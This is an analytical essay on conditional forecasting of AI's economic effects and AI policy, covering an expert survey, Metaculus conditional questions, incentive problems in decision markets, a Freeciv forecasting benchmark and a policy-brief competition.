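A single test is a narrow condition for a forecast, because AI can pass it without being very useful in practice. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) instead conditioned their forecasts on broad levels of AI capability. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average.

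Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as a person:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
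- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days.

The scenarios do not specify how widely people use the AI abilities they describe. On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%.

The table shows economists' median forecasts for the United States. Growth figures are annual averages for the five years before the date shown, and labour-force participation is the share of adults who have or are seeking work. The last two columns are averages of the scenario medians, one weighted by the economists' probabilities and the other by those of a reader who gives slow progress 10%, moderate progress 30% and rapid progress 60%.

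| Outcome | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Stated unconditional forecast | Average with economists' probabilities | Average with reader's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| Labour-productivity growth, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% | 60.8% | 59.9% |
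| Participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% | 57.6% | 56.0% |

Even with rapid AI progress, economists expected growth similar to America's after the Second World War. The AI specialists' median forecast for 2050 was higher, at 5.3%, but no group forecast anything near the 30% growth that some writers on AI have discussed. Labor force participation would fall from 62% in early 2026 to 55%. Karger and colleagues compare the rapid and slow scenarios to estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs. This is not a clean causal estimate because, as they acknowledge, worlds with rapid AI progress may differ in other ways.

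The economists' figures also depend on how the researchers weighted the responses. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey, and the economists who did were less experienced and more often European than those invited. Giving more weight to the under-represented groups lowered the rapid-progress forecasts of participation in 2050 from 58% to 55% and of GDP growth from 4.0% to 3.5%. The drop to 55% therefore depends considerably on a few heavily weighted respondents.

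### Putting the scenarios back together

For a single forecaster, the unconditional average must equal the scenario averages weighted by their probabilities. Applied to the economists' productivity medians, this gives

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.5% + 0.140 × 3.2% = 2.4%

but their stated forecast was 2.0%, the same as for slow progress. It looks as though they forgot about the other two scenarios.

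They may not have, because the rule applies to means and the survey asked for medians. Someone who gives growth of 2% a 90% chance and growth of 6% a 10% chance has a median of 2% but a mean of 2.4%.

Taking medians across people causes another discrepancy. Suppose three economists all expect 2% growth without rapid progress. Ann gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects it to bring 3% growth, Ben gives it 10% and expects 4%, and Cara gives it 70% and expects 4%. Their unconditional forecasts are 2.1%, 2.2% and 3.4%, and each is coherent. The panel's median forecast is 4% with rapid progress and 2% without it, and the average probability of rapid progress is 30%. Weighting the two medians by that probability gives 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 4% = 2.6%, but the panel's median unconditional forecast is 2.2%.

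The gap in the productivity forecasts therefore doesn't prove that they are incoherent, though they may be. The stated and calculated figures for GDP growth are within 0.1 points of each other. For participation in 2050, they are 0.7 points apart, which is a sixth of the difference between the slow and rapid scenarios. The productivity gap is a third of the corresponding difference.

People who disagree with the panel about AI progress can still use its scenario forecasts by substituting their own probabilities. A reader who gives rapid progress a 60% chance gets productivity growth of 2.9% instead of 2.4%. This estimate is rough because it averages medians, and it assumes that the reader accepts the economists' forecasts for each scenario. Those forecasts depended little on how likely the economists thought rapid progress was. The half who thought it less likely forecast GDP growth of 3.5%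 in 2030 if it happened, and the half who thought it more likely forecast 3.3%.

Economists may already consider rapid progress more likely than they did in the economics study. Those in FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey, gave it a median probability of 20% in February 2026, compared with 10% in the study, though the difference could also reflect who took part. Either way, moving 10 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress adds only 0.12 points to productivity growth.

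The probability of each scenario matters much more when the forecasts for the scenarios differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a later LEAP survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing over a tenth of the world's people by 2100 at 2% if AI progress by 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. A reader who moved 30 points of probability from slow to rapid would raise their estimate of the risk by 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 percentage points. The disagreement over AI progress would therefore greatly affect this reader's plans for a catastrophe but hardly affect their plans for the economy.

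### Checking individual answers

Medians across a panel can't show whose forecasts are incoherent, so Karger and colleagues checked each respondent's answers separately. The most important check was whether the unconditional forecast fell between the lowest and highest of the three scenario forecasts, as it must if the forecasts are coherent, whether they are means or medians.

Another check compared the unconditional forecast with the weighted average of the scenario forecasts. According to the printed formula, it flagged an answer only if the gap was more than five times the unconditional forecast. It would flag a 2% growth forecast only if the weighted average was above 12% or below −8%, and it could never flag a participation rate forecast of around 60%. Unless the formula contains a misprint, this check was useless for most outcomes.

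The other checks flagged likely mistakes, such as employment shares that added up to more than 100%, growth below −2% or above 30%, and effects of AI in the opposite direction from those in more than 85% of other responses. Answers flagged for that last reason could still be coherent. The researchers emailed the experts and superforecasters about flagged answers and told them that they didn't have to change anything that reflected their true beliefs. People who spent substantial time on revisions received an extra $50.

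The researchers excluded a forecast only if it still fell outside the range of the scenario forecasts. They didn't ask members of the public to revise their forecasts, and the main chart of GDP growth includes only 261 of the 401 members of the public, compared with 64 of the 69 economists. The checks made little difference to the medians. Economists' median forecast of GDP growth in 2030 with rapid AI progress went from 3.5% to 3.3%.

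These checks considered only central forecasts. For some outcomes, respondents also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, both unconditionally and for rapid progress. The researchers fitted a distribution to each set and worked out what it implied for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. If p is the probability of rapid progress, m a mean and v a variance (a measure of spread), then

v(overall) = p·v(rapid) + (1 − p)·v(other) + p(1 − p)·[m(rapid) − m(other)]²

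Suppose an economist thinks there is a 40% chance of rapid AI progress. They forecast growth with a mean of 2.5% and a variance of 1 overall, and with a mean of 4% and a variance of 4 if progress is rapid. Their mean for the other scenarios must then be 1.5%. The rapid scenario contributes 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 to the overall variance, and the difference between the means contributes 0.4 × 0.6 × 2.5² = 1.5. These add up to 3.1, which already exceeds the overall variance of 1, so the other scenarios would need a negative variance, which is impossible. The economist's overall growth forecast is too certain to be consistent with their uncertainty about AI.

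According to the study's text, 11% to 21% of economists' distributions failed in this way, depending on the question and date, but its detailed table shows about 6% to 16%. For the public, the table shows 22% to 42%. The fitted curves may have caused some failures. Keeping five or six numbers consistent is evidently hard, even for economists who have had a chance to revise them.

### What economists disagree about

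Karger and colleagues use the remaining distributions to test whether economists disagree mainly about how far AI will advance or about what it will do to the economy. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that they disagree about how far AI will advance. Karger and colleagues pick a scenario, then an economist, then a value from that economist's distribution, and measure how much each step contributes to the variance of the result.

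For GDP growth in 2030, 78.7% of the variance came from individual economists' uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and 16.1% came from disagreement between economists about growth in the same scenario. Uncertainty about which scenario would occur contributed 4.9%, and disagreement about how likely each scenario was contributed 0.3%. The gap between the two kinds of disagreement was larger for labor force participation in 2050, where disagreement about AI's effects accounted for 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about AI progress for 0.2%. AI specialists showed the same pattern.

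Part of the contrast arises because the method combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so two economists who disagree about which of those is likelier count as disagreeing about economic effects. This probably doesn't change the conclusion. Economists' probabilities of slow progress had a standard deviation of roughly 30 percentage points, and their growth forecasts for the two scenarios were 0.6 points apart. Multiplying these gives a standard deviation of about 0.2 points in growth, which accounts for less than 2% of the total variance. The paper also mentions that respondents may have imagined different mixtures of software and robotics under the same label.

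A more important limit is that disagreement about AI progress changes growth forecasts only in proportion to how much people expect that progress to affect growth. These economists expected rapid progress to add about a percentage point to growth, so a 10-point disagreement over its probability changes the growth forecast by 0.1 points. If they had expected 20% growth from it, the same disagreement would change the forecast by nearly 2 points. The result describes this panel well, but Cunningham could still be right about a debate that includes people who expect explosive growth.

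The economists disagreed considerably about the effects of AI progress. Under a rapid-progress scenario, those who expected GDP growth of at least 5% in 2030 gave a median forecast of 46.6% for labor force participation in 2050, compared with 58% among the rest. Better forecasts of AI capabilities would not help a government choose between these views, because both already assume rapid progress.

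### Six policies

The survey also asked how each of six policies would change growth and participation, compared with a future in which the United States adopted none of them. Respondents had to ignore the conditions under which each policy might pass. The table gives economists' median estimates for 2030, in percentage points, first unconditionally and then assuming rapid AI progress. Support is the share who favoured the policy with at most minor changes.

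| Policy | Effect on annual GDP growth | Effect on participation | Support among economists | Support among the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers in industries at risk of automation | +0.1; +0.2 | +0.5; +1.0 | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Longer and higher unemployment benefits for such workers | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | 0; 0 | −2.0; −2.0 | 37.4% | 47.9% |
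| Federal "Manhattan Project" to speed up AI | +0.3; +0.2 | 0; 0 | 55.8% | 44.6% |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 0; 0 | +1 to +2 | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The instruction to ignore how policies pass was especially important for basic income. Some respondents thought rapid AI progress would make basic income inevitable, so in an ordinary conditional forecast, jobs lost to AI would have looked like an effect of the policy.

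The policies' estimated effects on growth are small compared with the noise in the survey. Economists' median forecast for growth with rapid progress was 3.3% in the main questions, but 3.0% when the survey specified that none of the six policies was in force. That gap is as large as the biggest effect in the table, and the policies are unlikely to explain it, because economists gave most of them little chance of passing by the end of 2026. Asking directly how much a policy would change growth avoids some of this noise, because errors in the baseline matter less. Still, the results are better evidence that economists expect little extra growth from any of these policies than that the AI project would add exactly 0.3 points.

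The forecasts also don't explain which policies people want. Economists expected a job guarantee to raise participation more than any other listed policy, but they liked it least. Most of them supported better unemployment benefits, though they expected no change in either measure as a result. Some valued those benefits as a social stabiliser, an effect the survey didn't include among its forecasts.

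## Scoring and using conditional forecasts: Metaculus and the Swift Centre

Nobody can fully check the economists' estimates of what a basic income would do, because the United States cannot both adopt one and not adopt one. Metaculus therefore waits to see which branch of a condition occurs and scores only the forecasts for that branch.

### Conditional pairs

Metaculus (2023) introduced the "conditional pair", which links two existing yes-or-no questions, a "parent" (the condition) and a "child" (the outcome). Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves yes and another if it resolves no. In the launch example, the parent was whether the search engine Bing would have at least 5% of the market by March 2024. The child was whether the market value of Alphabet, which owns Google, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave this a 56% chance if Bing reached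 5% and a 44% chance if it did not.

If Bing falls short, Metaculus annuls the 56% forecast and scores the 44% forecast like any other. A forecaster who answered 56% and 44% would get the same score as one who answered 90% and 44%, although the second thinks Bing matters nearly four times as much. A policymaker who wants to know how much a law changes a risk needs the difference between the branches, but this method never scores that difference.

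By the law of total probability, the two forecasts imply that the unconditional chance of Alphabet's decline is between 44% and 56%, whatever Bing's chance of reaching 5%. A forecast of 30% on the child question's own page would contradict the pair.

This can easily happen, because different people may answer the parent, the child and the pair, and at different times. If Alphabet's shares soared, forecasters might update the child question and forget the pair. Metaculus's community prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and the site does not force the medians in a group of related questions to add up. The child's median can fall outside the range between the medians for the pair's two branches only if the forecasters or dates differ, someone's forecasts are incoherent, or people disagree about which branch makes the decline more likely.

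Even when one branch will be annulled, forecasters who can't influence the parent question do best by reporting what they believe on each branch. But the less likely a branch is to occur, the less they gain from researching it. Suppose a day's research would improve someone's expected Brier score on a branch by 0.05. The expected gain is 0.025 if the branch has a 50% chance of occurring, but only 0.001 if it has a 2% chance. The chance that an ambitious AI law passes is often closer to 2% than to 50%.

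For the same reason, someone can campaign for a law by understating the risk under it and will probably never be scored on that forecast. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* makes the same point about betting, where a trader loses nothing by misreporting in a market that the organisers later void.

Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) was a tournament of about 60 conditional questions, one a week from October 2023 to December 2024. A forecaster who answered them all would have made about 120 forecasts and been scored on at most half.

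### When forecasts affect the decision

So far, the forecasts have not influenced which branch occurs. Now suppose a government will adopt whichever of two policies has the lower forecast risk of harm. The forecaster knows that policy A carries a 50% risk and policy B a 90% risk.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Policy adopted | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 90% (honest) | A | 0.5² = 0.25 |
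| 95% (false) | 90% (honest) | B | 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 |

Lower scores are better, so the forecaster gets a better score by lying, and the public gets the more dangerous policy. The false forecast is never scored, because the government doesn't adopt A. The forecaster's record also looks good, since harm follows nine times out of ten when they forecast 90%.

Accuracy scores favour options whose results are easy to predict. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an extreme case in which an expert paid by the Brier score will recommend an option that is certain to end badly over the best option, which could lead to any of several outcomes with equal probability.

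Prediction markets create a different incentive to misreport, because they pay people for improving on the previous forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because B's forecast was already correct. If the expert instead pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert collects the reward for correcting A's forecast.

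Othman and Sandholm analysed this problem formally in 2010. As Chen and colleagues report, they proved that no scoring rule keeps such a market honest if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best. The remedy Chen and colleagues propose is to give every option some chance of adoption and divide each score by that chance. Suppose the government adopts the policy with the lower forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. The expected scores are then

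Honest: 0.95 × (0.25/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.09/0.05) = 0.34

False: 0.95 × (0.09/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.4525/0.05) = 0.54

where 0.4525 is the expected Brier score of a 95% forecast when the true risk is 50%. The adoption chances cancel out, so on average forecasters get the score they would have had if the government had tried both policies. Steering the decision no longer helps them. Chen and colleagues also prove that every option needs some chance of adoption if honesty is always to be the single best strategy.

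Under this remedy, the government in the example adopts the worse policy one time in 20, which raises the expected risk of harm from 50% to 52%. The government could cut B's chance to 0.1%, but it would then have to multiply the scores by 1,000 whenever B was drawn. As the smallest chance approaches zero, the organiser's maximum payout grows without limit. The method also assumes that forecasters care only about their average winnings, but many people would dislike a prize that depended so heavily on one draw.

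Few governments would agree to this. They would have to promise to sometimes adopt the policy they think is worse, and forecasters would have to believe that they would keep the promise after the draw. A minister could hardly defend a harmful AI law to a parliament or a court by saying that a lottery had chosen it. Lotteries are easier to accept for small, reversible decisions, such as which companies to inspect first. Hanson's proposal to reject a few approved policies at random would be easier for a government to accept, but policies that were not approved would have no chance of adoption, so it does not meet Chen and colleagues' condition.

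For decision-makers who won't randomise, Oesterheld and Conitzer propose giving the expert a share in the result. An expert who receives $1,000 if no harm occurs might expect to earn $500 on average by recommending policy A, but only $100 by recommending B. Offering the expert more shares at a range of prices also reveals how much they think a share is worth, and therefore how risky they think A is. But the method gives the expert no incentive to be accurate about B, so it cannot show how much harm choosing A avoids. If the government consults several experts, it must also stop them from betting on failure. Payment has to wait for the outcome, which for many AI risks means decades.

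These distortions matter little while officials merely glance at forecasts. They would become serious if forecasting succeeded in its aim of guiding policy.

### Running both branches in a simulation

A computer game can run the same world with and without an intervention. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. AI models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast its state between 30 and 210 turns later. To test a conditional forecast, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and play on, which gives them an outcome for each branch. Because they make the change themselves, no other factor could have caused both the change and the outcome.

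The experiment tested two changes: switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. For each, it compared forecasts made with and without knowledge of the change, scoring both against what happened in the altered world. All nine models in the main comparison did better on average when told about the change. The gains were 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

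That is a modest test of causal reasoning, because 500 gold would more than double any civilisation's treasury in the paper's sample world, so a model could improve some forecasts by simple addition. The models also forecast poorly without any intervention. Their average Brier scores on yes-or-no questions ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

A control experiment with another model, Claude Opus 4.5, is harder to interpret. When the researchers added a condition that changed nothing, the model's score barely moved, from 0.169 to 0.165. When the condition was a switch to a republic, its score worsened to 0.360. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". That may be true, but the scores don't show that the model understood the effects of becoming a republic.

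Ten people also tried the game, without interventions, and their combined forecasts were about as accurate as spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. Lee and colleagues call the intervention results demonstrations and plan to replay each world many times to estimate the true probability of an outcome. With enough worlds, researchers could use a simulation to identify forecasters, human or AI, who are good at predicting the effects of a change. Those forecasters might not be as good at predicting the effects of an AI law, because legislators don't follow fixed rules as Freeciv's computer players do.

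### The 2023 workshop

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop on reducing risk from AI. The institute, a non-profit, had recently called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI. About 20 professional forecasters and subject experts took part, and on average five or six answered each question. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, asked experts which developments would lead to each, and built questions around the most important developments.

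One worry was that AI agents would improve themselves. Programs such as Auto-GPT had begun to run a language model in a loop through its API, the interface software uses to send it requests. Participants considered a rule to stop models from calling their own APIs. They also considered export controls that would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to openly release a model above a certain power. The table gives the main conditional forecasts Metaculus reported.

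| Outcome | Condition | If it holds | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents improve themselves | API restrictions | 67% | 90% |
| AI agents improve themselves | API restrictions and export controls | 60% | 90% |
| More than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 | Limits on computing power | 68% | 51% |
| US limits on computing power by 2025 | A moderate AI catastrophe happens first | 30% | 10% |

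The first three rows are policy-conditional forecasts. The last uses a catastrophe as an indicator of what governments will do. It could help someone decide whether to have a bill ready, but it doesn't show whether the bill would work. The threshold for a "moderate catastrophe" was also low. A disaster qualified if it led a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly, and participants gave this an 80% chance of happening by 2030.

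Participants thought API restrictions had only a 7% chance of being in force by 2027, and that both policies together had a 5% chance. Metaculus argued that raising the chance of API restrictions could have a high impact. If the 23-point difference is causal, doubling the chance of restrictions to 14% would lower the risk of self-improvement by about 1.6 points (0.07 × 23).

The same numbers hint that API restrictions would do little by themselves. Suppose that they all came from one person. In five of the seven percentage points where API restrictions are in force, export controls are in force too. The 67% must then be an average of the 60% risk with both policies and the risk x with API restrictions alone:

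67% = (5/7) × 60% + (2/7) × x, so x = 84.5%

API restrictions alone would then lower the risk by only 5.5 points from 90%. This result is fragile because x falls to 76% if the chance of both policies is 4% instead of 5%, and medians from a handful of people don't necessarily combine this way. But a government choosing between the policies would need a forecast for each one alone, and Metaculus reported neither.

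Metaculus also does not mention any instruction to assume that the policies took effect immediately, so confounding could account for part of the differences. For instance, Congress might restrict APIs only after agents have begun to improve themselves. Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that further thought or evidence could easily change them. Its report on the workshop describes no decision that changed as a result.

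### The Swift Centre's competition

*Telling the Future*, a newsletter, quotes a January 2022 Twitter thread by Michael Story, the founder of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting. Story wrote that after years of forecasting and more than 1,000 questions, it was "surprisingly hard to find" a forecast that had changed someone's course of action and clearly benefited them. Story thought most people involved were more interested in comparing forecasters and methods than in using the forecasts. The idea for the Centre came partly from this observation.

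In February 2026 the Swift Centre launched a competition to turn forecasts into advice. The Centre's professional forecasters predicted developments in five areas over the next 18 to 24 months: the autonomy of leading AI systems, jobs in British finance and IT, a possible AI market crash, decisions by G20 countries on autonomous weapons, and biological threats involving language models. Entrants chose one forecast and wrote a short brief for the relevant British Secretary of State. They had to set out up to three options, explain the risks, costs and implementation of each, and recommend one.

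The competition attracted 29 submissions, on subjects including India's exposure to a crash in AI chips and British doctrine on autonomous weapons. Judges with experience in fields such as national security and energy graded them. The Swift Centre said it would help the best entrants reach decision-makers, but it did not report that any decision had changed.

The five forecasts were about events, not about what would happen under a stated policy. The Swift Centre describes policy work as predicting what the future is likely to be and predicting how an intervention would change it. In the competition, professional forecasters made the first prediction and left the second to the entrants. The outline of the brief didn't include a probability of the outcome under each option, though it would have been a natural place for one. Three options and a baseline of doing nothing would have required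 only four conditional forecasts.

The Centre's main argument is about timing and format. It describes an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation, and argues that most AI safety work arrives much earlier, when people are still identifying problems. The Centre says it has had more success going straight to the stage where officials write options for a minister, or even supplying draft legislation. A study that needs months to recruit a panel and hours of each panelist's time would struggle to meet a 48-hour deadline unless someone had anticipated the question.

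### Whether policymakers use them

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, argues that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because forecasts don't show how decisions affect outcomes. It therefore calls for forecasts "structured around conditional questions", such as how AI progress would vary under different investment or diplomatic strategies. Sarma and colleagues also expect that senior officials will have to direct agencies to use forecasts in planning, because agencies rarely do so on their own.

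A practitioner's experience supports the first part of this argument. At a June 2026 conference described by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), the former US homeland security official Juliette Kayyem said that disaster managers should judge success by the harm they avoid. If 4,000 people die instead of 100,000, that is a success. An official judged this way needs an estimate of the harm that would have happened otherwise, which an unconditional forecast can't provide.

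FRI has more experience than most in producing such estimates. Its chief executive says that conditional policy forecasts are often the ones decision-makers find most helpful, but counts fitting them to decision-makers' actual needs among the field's big challenges. At the Harvard conference, Karger argued that researchers too often start from the academic literature when they should start from questions policymakers care about. Unlike the RAND proposal, which would change the form of the question, Karger's advice concerns who chooses it.

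It is unclear from the public evidence how much either change would help. FRI says that its work has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models' capabilities and has reached senior US national security officials, but most of the details are confidential. In its clearest public example, the 2022 tournament partly inspired the funder Coefficient Giving to request proposals for better AI benchmarks. Forecasters had expected most existing benchmarks to be largely solved within a few years, and progress on them did little to explain disagreements about AI's impact. But this was a philanthropic grant programme, and it did not depend on a forecast of a government policy's effects.

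Researchers could test the RAND argument by giving some officials conditional forecasts and others unconditional ones, then comparing their decisions. FRI expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster to produce. Officials could then ask their own questions, using confidential documents, and get answers in time for a decision. They would still need a reason to trust those answers. So far, AI forecasts of interventions have been scored on every branch only in the strategy game Freeciv, on questions about republics and gold.
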